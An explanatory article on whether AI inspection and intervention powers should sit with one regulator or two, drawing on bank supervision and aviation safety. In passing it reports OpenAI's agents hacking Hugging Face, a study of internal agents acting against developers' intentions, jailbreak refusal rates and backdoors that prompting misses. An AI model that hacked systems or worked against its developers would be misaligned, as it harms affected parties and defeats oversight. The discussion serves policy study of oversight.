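# Separating the power to inspect AI systems from the power to intervene in them

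## What it means to inspect an AI system and to intervene in one

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on two powers over the companies that build it. Inspection power is the legal or contractual right to obtain documents, query or test a model, see its internals, or question staff, without changing anything. Intervention power is the right to make a developer change, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model, or to do so directly. One body can hold both powers, or different bodies can hold one each. The choice matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, once those models are deployed, whether to the public, to selected customers or only to the developer's own staff.

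### From a finding to an action

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Three months later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced that the model could break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, which AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and that a typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

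That finding did not determine how anyone should respond. AISI ran the tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is good evidence of what the model can do but weak evidence of what a member of the public can get out of it. Anyone deciding on a response would also need to know how well the safeguards hold, what honest users would lose from a restriction, and whether attackers could switch to another tool. OpenAI reported that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More testing would not settle whether the remaining 8.5% is tolerable, because that is a judgement.

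Evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular, a private firm that specialises in cybersecurity tests, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This assessment was milder than AISI's. The two teams tested the model against different targets, so both may be right, but an official who had read only one assessment might reasonably have chosen a different response.

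Carrying out a decision is a further step, and here it fell to OpenAI, which controls access to the model. OpenAI had already chosen to make the model refuse more requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. AISI had no power to order anything stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had complained in July that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber-defence agency, did respond publicly with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning to organisations at large, which are the potential victims.

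### Degrees of inspection

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of what an inspector might ask for, with more than thirty kinds of access. These fall into roughly six levels, ordered by how far into the company they let the inspector go.

Reading documents is the lightest form of inspection. An inspector might see training records, internal test results, incident reports, board minutes or logs of how the company used its computing power. Documents can reveal things that no test of the model would, such as managers overriding a warning. But the inspector sees only what the company wrote down and chose to hand over, which is sometimes very little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI merely attested to METR, a research organisation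 that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Querying the model means sending it prompts and studying the answers. Specialists call this black-box access, and it is often all that outside evaluators get. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill. One success proves that a model has an ability, but even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

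An evaluator can mistake a model that refuses to write malware for one that is unable to, because the two look much alike from outside. Testing with safeguards off helps avoid this mistake. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and place separate filters around them. To measure the most a model can do, an evaluator needs the filters disabled and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, only the developer can supply these. The developer has some reason to hesitate, since a dishonest evaluator could use such a version to mount a real attack.

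Examining a model's weights and internal activity is a deeper form of inspection than prompting it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. With partial ("grey-box") access, an evaluator might see the scores the model gives to each possible next word, or retrain it on chosen data. With full ("white-box") access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues argue that full access can expose dangerous behaviour that prompting misses entirely, and that prompting alone has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Full access also helps an outsider reconstruct the company's trade secrets, but the company can reduce that risk by letting evaluators run their tools remotely while the weights stay on its servers.

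*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) separates permission to read a model's internals from permission to write to them, and some tests need permission to write. Retraining a copy of a model to see what abilities emerge is still inspection, because it doesn't change the model that customers use. Retraining the customers' model would be intervention.

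Working on site lets inspectors see material that the company will not send out. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the published report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases METR marked in the text.

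Inspectors can question staff to learn things that nobody wrote down, in anything from formal interviews with directors to casual conversation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this both for checking documents and for topics that the documents cover badly. Employees may be mistaken or afraid for their jobs, which is why the same paper treats legal protection for whistleblowers as a complement to audits.

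These degrees are not strictly ordered, since an inspector can interview staff without having any access to the model. Time and money matter about as much as depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an audit at the best level of current practice costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that one at the next level up costs $1 million or more. They judged in January 2026 that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company were not yet feasible.

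### Degrees of intervention

Intervention includes many measures short of a "kill switch", though public debate often reduces it to that alone. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want a kill switch have left unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) sets out a range of lesser measures for developers to apply themselves, and an outside authority could order most of them. Together with the milder and earlier steps a government could take, these measures make up seven degrees of intervention.

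| Degree | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Advice | A recommendation that the developer, or the model's users, may ignore |
| Required mitigation | The model stays available, but the developer must add or strengthen a safeguard, such as a filter that catches malware in the model's output |
| Limits on users or uses | Bans on some users, access for approved users only, caps on prompts per hour, no web browsing, no high-stakes applications |
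| Blocked release | The developer may not put a new model or version into use |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes a model off the market, but keeps it and may still use it internally |
| Alteration of the model | The developer retrains the model to remove or suppress an ability |
| Full shutdown | Every copy under the developer's control stops running, inside the company too; at the extreme, the developer destroys the weights |

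The measures in the middle of the table are useful because they can be selective. In one scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, a company finds that criminals are running its model as an autonomous agent, so it caps hourly prompts for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. Withdrawing a model allows no exceptions, and it causes more disruption as other businesses build on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either, so those cases are poor guides to the disruption that withdrawing a model used by hospitals or power companies would cause.

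Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally, which carries its own risks. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. An order that covers only sales would not stop those agents. A full shutdown would, but it involves a series of physical steps at the data centre and is harder than the phrase "kill switch" implies.

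Alteration ranks high in the table because it changes the model itself for every user and its success is hard to confirm. Common training methods steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. An authority that orders an alteration therefore needs another inspection to learn whether it worked.

### Served models and published weights

Most of these measures assume that the developer still controls the model, which is true of a served model. Users send prompts over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and the weights stay on those computers. The developer can add a filter overnight, close an account or stop serving the model altogether.

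Other developers, including Meta with Llama 4 and the Chinese developers of Qwen and DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026). A developer can close its download page, but neither it nor a government can recall the copies, because they are on the computers of unknown people in many countries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists this spread of capabilities as one of the three main difficulties in regulating frontier models.

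Publishing a model's weights thus makes inspection easier and intervention much harder. Outsiders can examine the weights without asking permission, although the training data and the company's records may stay private. Authorities can block the release in advance, but no later measure reaches every copy. After release, they can warn potential victims or pursue people who misuse the model, and a required safeguard constrains only those who choose to leave it in place. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for published models that predict and design proteins, but that it did not necessarily last once someone retrained the model.

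It is less clear how much harm published models already do. The NCSC said in November that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But it added that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so its concern was speed, scale and cost.

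A served model also becomes a published one, for purposes of control, if someone steals or leaks its weights.

### Legal authority and practical ability

Legal authority is the right to order an action or to take it lawfully, while practical ability is having the access, skill and equipment to carry it out. Often one person has the authority and another has the ability.

Developers have most of the practical ability to inspect AI systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by their access: the owner of a model sees its internals, a business that uses someone else's model sees its own logs and prompts, and an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs. To see more, the regulator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model. A law that entitles a regulator to examine weights does not by itself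 provide a machine to run them on or staff who can interpret them.

Private auditors such as METR and Irregular have the skill to inspect AI systems, but their rights to do so come from contracts with the developers. Government evaluators have public standing but may have no stronger right of access. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Yet ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched the model in September 2026 without giving AISI access before release. A month earlier, the UK's AI minister had declined to rule out legislation on such testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

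Regulators can use only the powers that statute grants them. A head of government may have much broader emergency or national-security powers but few technical staff to advise on their use. The leading example of national-security intervention is the US directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026, which came three days after one launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Courts can suspend, overturn or enforce an order, but only when someone brings a case, and they rely on others for the evidence. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that many models run on, could stop a model by disconnecting the machines, but they have no public mandate to judge whether it ought to stop.

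### Three ways to connect inspection to intervention

In a combined design, one body both inspects and intervenes. European market-surveillance authorities, for example, spot-check consumer products on sale and can order recalls or fines. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a similar design for AI in Britain, with a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm.

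In a referral design, the inspector reports its findings to a separate body, which decides whether to intervene. In many countries, for example, a doctor who concludes that a patient is no longer fit to drive can notify the licensing authority, which then decides whether to take the licence away.

A trigger rule, set in advance, requires a stated action once someone makes a stated finding. The judgement about when to act is therefore made when the threshold is written. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices have fallen by a set percentage, without an official having to decide at the time. *Deployment Corrections* suggests automatic triggers for failures that unfold quickly, and manual ones for problems that the thresholds miss or that need careful thought. A trigger rule can operate in either a combined or a referral design.

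Under a combined design, AISI could itself have ordered OpenAI to tighten access to GPT-6 Astra on 1 December. Under a referral design, it would have sent its report to a regulator or minister with the power to do so. A trigger rule would have needed a threshold, and one was available on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported the rating, but no law in Britain attached a consequence to a "Critical" rating.

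## Why one body or two: incentives, information and error

Anyone with the power to stop an AI model can mistakenly leave a dangerous model in use or stop a safe one. Economists have studied for decades how dividing powers between regulators affects these mistakes, mostly in banking. Their results conflict. Taking the decision to intervene away from the inspector can make action on known dangers more likely, but it can also leave more dangers undiscovered.

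### When stopping a model is right

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, given everything the authority knows. Let H be the harm if the model is dangerous and stays in use, and let S be the loss from stopping a safe model, including lost business and lost benefits to users. The expected harm from leaving the model running is pH, and the expected loss from stopping it is (1 − p)S. Stopping is right when pH is greater than (1 − p)S, or equivalently when p > S/(S + H).

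Suppose S is 1 and H is 19, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. These numbers, like the others in the calculations below, are only illustrative. An authority that followed this rule would often stop models that turned out to be safe. Of the models with a 6% chance of danger, for example, 94 in 100 would be safe. Stopping them all would still be right, because a disaster does so much more harm than a false alarm.

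Nobody has good estimates of H for frontier AI, and the threshold is sensitive to H. The threshold would rise to 34% if H were a tenth as large and drop to about 0.5% if H were ten times larger. Two officials who agree about the evidence on a model could therefore disagree about whether to stop it because they assume different values of H.

Milder measures have lower thresholds. Suppose a mandatory filter causes a loss of 0.1 when the model is safe and prevents half the harm when it is dangerous. Requiring the filter is better than doing nothing once p, the chance of danger, exceeds about 1%. At 3%, the authority should require the filter and leave the model in use.

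So far the authority has cared only about the public. Suppose instead that an inspector approved the model in spring and finds signs in autumn that the approval was a mistake. Stopping the model means admitting the mistake, which damages the inspector's reputation by R whether or not the model proves dangerous. The inspector now stops the model only if pH exceeds (1 − p)S + R, so the threshold for p rises to (S + R)/(S + H). With R = 2, it is 3/20, or 15%. If the chance of danger is between 5% and 15%, the inspector leaves the model running when it should be stopped. At 10%, the public's expected loss is 1.9 if the model keeps running and 0.9 if it is stopped.

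If a disaster would also expose the miss, so that the inspector incurs R then too, the threshold falls only to 13.6%, because stopping the model makes the embarrassment certain when it would otherwise be unlikely.

Self-interest can also make an official too quick to act. An official who is blamed for disasters but hears few complaints about lost benefits may count only half of S, which lowers the threshold to 2.6%. Giving the decision to a different body removes one distortion but may introduce another.

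### Reputation and delay

The economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor made the reputational argument about bank regulators in 1993. In their theory, a regulator knows how good it is at monitoring banks, but the public has to infer this from outcomes. Closing a bank suggests that the monitoring failed, so a regulator that cares about its reputation closes banks later than taxpayers would want. The theory assumes that the regulator is self-interested and that outsiders can't observe its skill. In practice, bank supervisors have left known problems alone. Both assumptions also seem plausible for AI evaluation, where few outsiders can tell a thorough test from a poor one.

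Boot and Thakor returned to the subject in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), pointing out that regulators now have a wider range of tools for dealing with a distressed bank, which makes it harder to align their interests with the taxpayer's. The same would hold for an AI regulator that can choose among advice, filters, user limits and withdrawal. An authority that wants to avoid admitting a mistake can choose a measure that is too weak and describe it as proportionate, rather than do nothing.

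A regulator may also delay for a more public-spirited reason. When it closes a bank it had vetted, depositors may doubt the other banks it vetted and withdraw their money, which can ruin sound banks. This reason looks weaker for AI. Customers who lose confidence in a regulator's approvals might switch models or stop using them, which would be costly but would not destroy a safe model.

A separate decision-maker who never approved the model has no earlier mistake to admit, so its threshold returns to 5%. But the inspector still writes the report. If it approved the model in spring and re-examines it in autumn, a troubling finding would damage its reputation, and it can call the evidence inconclusive. Separation therefore helps most when somebody else can check the finding. AISI and Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra, so neither could have suppressed the findings alone. A combined body could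 get some of the same benefit by giving the second examination to staff who took no part in the first.

### Capture

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the company it oversees at the public's expense. Bribery is the crudest cause, but officials may also hope for a job at the company, depend on it for information, or come to share its views.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, find that dividing work between regulators who do not have the public interest at heart can limit the damage they do. A single regulator who sees everything knows exactly what its silence is worth to the company and can set the terms of a deal accordingly. When two regulators each see only part of the information, neither knows what the other has found, so each has to offer terms that the company would accept whatever its true situation. Those terms are less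 lucrative for the regulators, so the state can keep both honest more cheaply. They show that this result holds under different assumptions about the company's preferences and the timing of events, but only as long as the regulators limit themselves to offers the company would always accept.

Their argument supports having several inspectors more than it supports a referral design, because under referral a developer can avoid an order by capturing either the inspector or the decision-maker. If the developer has a 10% chance of capturing any given body, independently of the others, it escapes a combined body 10% of the time and a separate inspector and decision-maker 19% of the time. To do as well as the combined body, the split would have to cut each one's chance of capture to about 5%. Adding a second inspector who can report directly to the decision-maker does much more to prevent a buried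 finding, since the chance of capturing both inspectors is only 1%.

Those numbers don't measure the opposite danger, that an official orders a shutdown for bad reasons. A referral design guards against that if the order legally requires a finding that the official does not control.

### What happens to inspection when someone else decides

The main economic argument against separation is that inspection is hard work, and inspectors may do less of it if they cannot decide what happens as a result.

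*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its theory, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort to learn which of several projects is best, and their preferences partly differ. A superior with formal authority picks her own favourite if she learns enough to form a view. If she learns nothing, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate suggests, which gives him real authority.

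The subordinate has more reason to look for the best project when he has the right to decide. Let b be his gain if his own favourite project goes ahead, and βb his expected gain from the superior's favourite, where β is at most 1 and measures how far their interests overlap. Let E be the chance that the superior is informed. If she has the right to decide, finding the best project is worth (1 − E)b to him, because his discovery matters only when she is uninformed. If he has the right to decide, it is worth (1 − βE)b, because without a discovery he can still fall back on her suggestion. With E at 0.5 and β at 0.4, finding the best project is worth 0.5b to him when she decides and 0.8b when he does. In the full theory, the superior also puts in less effort when the subordinate decides, which widens the gap.

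Applied to AI oversight, with the inspector as subordinate, this implies a trade-off between the inspector's motive to investigate and an independent check on the inspector's judgment. A minister with no technical staff will usually accept the inspector's recommendation, which gives the inspector a strong reason to work hard but makes the separation mostly a formality. A minister with a strong technical staff can offer a real second opinion, but this weakens the inspector's motive to investigate. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency and overload shift real authority to the subordinate, since the superior has no time to look into the matter. Decisions about a fast-moving AI incident would often be made under those conditions.

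Who has the right to decide also affects what the inspector reports. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may withhold early information when his interests differ enough from his superior's, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A subordinate who has the right to decide does not face this risk, and always gains when his superior knows more.

This theory is about people choosing projects inside organisations, and it fits safety inspection imperfectly. Many inspectors presumably want to find dangers whoever decides what to do about them, and a statute can require them to look. Aghion and Tirole also assume for simplicity that the subordinate does not respond to money, so an authority could do better than their theory suggests if it rewarded good inspection directly.

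Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, come closer to the regulatory case. They have in mind the euro area, where the European Central Bank has authority over banks but relies heavily on national supervisors for information. In their theory, a local supervisor chooses how much effort to put into inspecting a bank, and more effort makes it more likely to find out how risky the bank's investments are. Nobody can intervene without that evidence. The local supervisor decides what to do under local supervision, but under central supervision it must pass its findings to a central body, which decides. Carletti and colleagues assume that it reports honestly, so the only question is how much effort it puts into inspection.

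They focus on the case where the central body is tougher than the local one, perhaps because it cares less about losing a national champion. The central body would then intervene in some moderately risky banks that the local supervisor would leave alone. Finding evidence on such a bank makes the local supervisor worse off, so it has a reason not to look. But the tougher standard also makes compliance more costly, so some banks that used to comply take bigger risks instead and hope to escape notice. The local supervisor wants to catch those banks, which gives it a reason to look harder.

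The net effect depends on how much the two supervisors disagree. Inspection effort rises and banks become safer when they disagree slightly, but effort falls when they disagree a lot. It can fall to zero, and in that case the central body would do better to hand the decision back. The published version of *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* keeps both results. So the common summary, that supervisors who do not decide gather less information, is right only when the disagreement is large.

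In a numerical example in the 2017 version, the central body sees intervention as about half as costly as the local supervisor does. The local supervisor's chance of discovering a bank's true position is 4.1% when it decides on intervention itself. Central control has three possible outcomes, and the chance is about 1.5% in two of them and zero in the third. Yet the average probability that a bank's investments pay off is 66.9% under local control and 66.8% in the best central outcome so, at least with these numbers, inspection can fall sharply with little loss of safety. The central body does slightly better by keeping control, as long as some inspection continues.

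In AI oversight the disagreement may well be reversed, with worried evaluators reporting to a minister who is reluctant to act. Carletti and colleagues say that a mismatch in either direction can distort inspection, though they do not analyse the case of a lenient decision-maker. An inspector who expects nothing to follow from a finding probably has less reason to spend weeks looking for one.

Two studies of bank supervision provide evidence on part of this question. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, all of which raised their risk of failure. *Supranational supervision* compares central with local bank supervisors and finds that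 the central supervisor ended the favourable treatment local supervisors had given larger banks, but had less information about the banks it oversaw. Both results show that a supervisor's closeness to the company affects how much it knows. Neither isolates the effect of a referral design, which would keep the inspector close to the company but take away the inspector's power to decide.

### Which agency should hold which power

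When several public bodies have a stake in a decision, the best one to make it may be the one whose own losses most resemble the public's. Rafael Repullo explored this idea in 2000 for emergency loans to banks. A central bank that makes such a loan could lose the money it lent, while the deposit insurer, which repays customers if the bank fails, could lose money whether or not it lends. Each agency decides with its own finances in mind. Repullo concluded that the central bank should decide when the bank's cash shortage is small, and the deposit insurer should decide when the shortage is large.

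Charles Kahn and João Santos asked more broadly who should lend to, insure, supervise and close banks. In *Allocating bank regulatory powers* (2001; later published as a journal article, Kahn and Santos 2005), they found that a single regulator monitors banks too little and may also tolerate weak ones for too long. One of their remedies is to let the deposit insurer close banks and have it insure the central bank's emergency loans as well, so that the insurer pays for the consequences of its own delay. This works only if the authorities can fix the interest rate on emergency loans in advance.

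In Kahn and Santos's account, putting all the powers in one body harms both inspection and action, whereas Aghion and Tirole's reasoning would suggest that inspection improves. The two theories assume different agencies with different costs, so neither refutes the other, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat better inspection as a guaranteed benefit of combining powers.

In their comment on Repullo's paper, *Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?*, Kahn and Santos also criticised him for assuming that agencies share what they know. They argue that the conflicts of interest that lead regulators to choose different policies also give them reasons to withhold information from one another. A referral design depends on this sharing. A legal duty to hand over findings would help, but it is much easier to enforce for a finished report than for a half-formed suspicion.

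AI has no close counterpart to the deposit insurer. No public body automatically pays when a model causes harm, so a legislature cannot simply let an agency that already bears the cost decide when to intervene.

### A worked comparison

These arguments depend on what share of dangers a regime detects and what share of those it acts on. The product of the two is the share of dangers it stops.

| Regime | Dangers detected | Share of those acted on | Dangers stopped |
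|---|---|---|---|
| Combined body | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Split regime | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Split regime with weaker detection | 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the first two rows, the combined body finds far more but is reluctant to act, and the split regime performs better. If detection under the split regime falls from 60% to 50%, the combined body performs better. The two perform equally when that rate is 54%.

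An advantage of six percentage points disappears if the separate decision-maker rejects one finding in ten, which is not unusual for a minister or a court. It also disappears if a tenth of the harm occurs while the file passes from one body to the other.

The table leaves out false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the combined body stops 27 of them and the split regime stops 30. With H at 19, stopping those three extra models is a gain of 57. With S at 1, the split regime loses that whole gain if it also stops 57 more safe models than the combined body does, which is 6% of the 950 safe ones. That is a real possibility, because a decision-maker who acts on every finding can't filter out an inspector's mistakes.

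Nobody has measured these rates for AI. Boot and Thakor give a reason to expect a combined body to act less often than it should, and Carletti and colleagues give conditions under which a split regime would detect less, but the size of either effect is unknown. A legislature choosing a design could ask which rate is lower in its own country and whether a smaller change than reorganisation would raise it. For example, a combined body that acted on 70% of its findings instead of 60% would stop 63% of dangers, more than the split regime does.

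### Do companies tell more to an inspector who cannot punish them?

Detection also depends on what developers volunteer. They know things about their models that no outsider would think to look for, and they may be more open with an inspector who has no power over them. American aviation is the usual example of this openness.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise the regulator and the airlines equally freely. The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, must answer them within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Federal law also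 keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, which removes one reason for companies to stay silent.

This separation covers only accident investigation, which is independent of the FAA. The FAA both regulates airlines and manufacturers and carries out their routine inspection. That arrangement did not prevent the FAA's delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, which it had certified in 2017. After one crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that about 15 more fatal crashes would follow over the life of the fleet if the fault was not fixed. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them in March 2019, three days after a second crash and later than most other countries. Boot and Thakor's theory would predict this delay from a regulator that had approved the aircraft,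 but the FAA may also have sincerely and mistakenly believed that the interim warning would be enough.

The best evidence on candour comes from confidential reporting of near-misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a crash after the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier, and United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations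 if the pilot reported promptly. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

That history supports the claim that people confess more readily to a body that cannot punish them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. No one ran the same scheme under the FAA for comparison. The waiver also gives pilots a reason to file, and it has value only because the FAA can punish them, so their candour depends partly on a credible threat from another body. American airlines also run reporting programmes that employees use heavily, even though an FAA official sits on the committee that reviews each case, together with the company and usually the union. A believable promise about how the authorities will use a report seems to matter most, and a regulator with full powers can make one.

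Companies may also behave differently from individual pilots. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the workers on the team concerned. Boeing sent them soon after she complained in public. The NTSB could not fine Boeing, but that may not have been enough to get quick cooperation because other authorities and private plaintiffs could still act against the company. An AI developer would reason the same way about an evaluator that refers its findings to a regulator.

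Inspection can reduce the amount of information produced. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, consider a bank that builds several statistical models of its own risks and chooses which to show the regulator. The regulator can uncover the others by monitoring the bank, but the bank responds by producing less information. Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that intensive monitoring is worthwhile when the bank's private gain from the information is either very high or very low. AI developers probably need to test their models' coding ability for commercial reasons, whether or not they are inspected. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model helps with weapons, so fear of what an inspector might do with the results is more likely to discourage those tests.

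Aviation's method of protecting its sources would be hard to copy for AI. Removing the names from a pilot's report hides one person among many thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a description of the model would often identify the developer. NASA can also protect a pilot who admits a mistake because the safety lesson usually does not require anyone to act against that pilot. But a report that a deployed model is dangerous is useful mainly because someone can then restrict the model. An authority could credibly promise not to fine a developer for reporting such a danger promptly, but it could not sensibly promise to leave the model in use.

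## From findings to closure in bank supervision

Governments have supervised banks for far longer than anyone has tested AI models, and bank failures leave unusually good records of what supervisors knew and when they acted. American regulators mostly combine inspection and intervention in one agency, with a second agency as backup. The European Union divides the decision to close a large bank among several bodies.

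### The steps in an American case

Who supervises an American bank depends on its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. State banking departments charter state banks and share their supervision with a federal agency. The Federal Reserve fills that role for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) does so for the rest. The FDIC also insures each customer's deposits, generally up to $250,000.

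Between visits, examiners follow a bank through the accounts it files every quarter. On a visit, they read loan files, question managers and rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials of these six parts give the rating its name, CAMELS. Examiners mark each part and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5, using judgement rather than an average to set the overall mark. The FDIC includes banks with an overall mark of 4 or 5 on its list of problem banks.

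Examiners report specific weaknesses to the bank as findings. A "matter requiring attention" (MRA) is an instruction to correct a weakness, and the Federal Reserve also issues "matters requiring immediate attention" (MRIAs). If these findings aren't enough, the agency can take enforcement action. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, distinguishes informal from formal actions. Informal actions, such as a memorandum of understanding with the bank's board, are confidential and carry no penalties. Formal actions include cease-and-desist orders, fines and the removal of executives, and the agency publishes and enforces them.

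The authority that chartered a bank normally decides whether to close it, so the OCC closes national banks and the states close state-chartered banks. The FDIC then takes over as receiver. It pays out the insured deposits or transfers them to another bank, and sells what it can, often over a weekend. The owners of a national bank have 30 days to challenge the receivership in court, but the FDIC has usually sold the business by then.

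The FDIC also has backup powers over banks that another agency supervises. It can examine any insured bank to judge the risk to the deposit insurance fund. It can recommend enforcement to the main supervisor and, if that agency neither acts nor offers an acceptable plan within 60 days, take the action itself. It can also appoint itself receiver to limit a loss to the fund. These powers are close to the role that Kahn and Santos wanted for the deposit insurer.

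Backup powers are of little use without access to the bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), since abolished, supervised Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets. In 2008 the FDIC thought the bank was in worse shape than its rating of 3 implied. But under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show heightened risk before sending in its own examiners, and the OTS resisted giving them full access. The OTS downgraded the bank to 4 only a week before closing it that September. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) recounts that congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on regulators who were at odds and slow to correct the bank's problems. The agencies widened the FDIC's access in 2010.

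### Prompt corrective action

During the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. This forbearance, an authority's choice not to act on a problem it knows about, greatly increased the cost to taxpayers. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a trigger rule that requires regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls.

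Capital is roughly what would be left if a bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $95 million has capital of $5 million, or 5% of its assets. If it writes off $3.1 million of bad loans, about 3% of its assets, it loses most of its capital. It then has $1.9 million of capital against $96.9 million of assets, which is just under 2%.

The rule uses several versions of this ratio. The leverage ratio compares the strongest forms of capital, known as Tier 1, with total assets. The risk-based ratios give more weight to riskier assets, and one of them also counts weaker forms of capital. The thresholds below applied during the financial crisis, and regulators have since raised some of them.

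| Category | Total risk-based, Tier 1 risk-based and leverage ratios | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10%, 6% and 5% | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8%, 4% and 4% | The bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Any ratio below 8%, 4% or 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
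| Significantly undercapitalised | Any ratio below 6%, 3% or 3% | The regulator must also take a stronger step, such as forcing a share sale, a merger or a change of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity (roughly, Tier 1 capital without intangible assets) of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or a similar regime within 90 days, unless an exception applies |

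One weak ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. In GAO's example, a growing bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalised because of the last figure alone.

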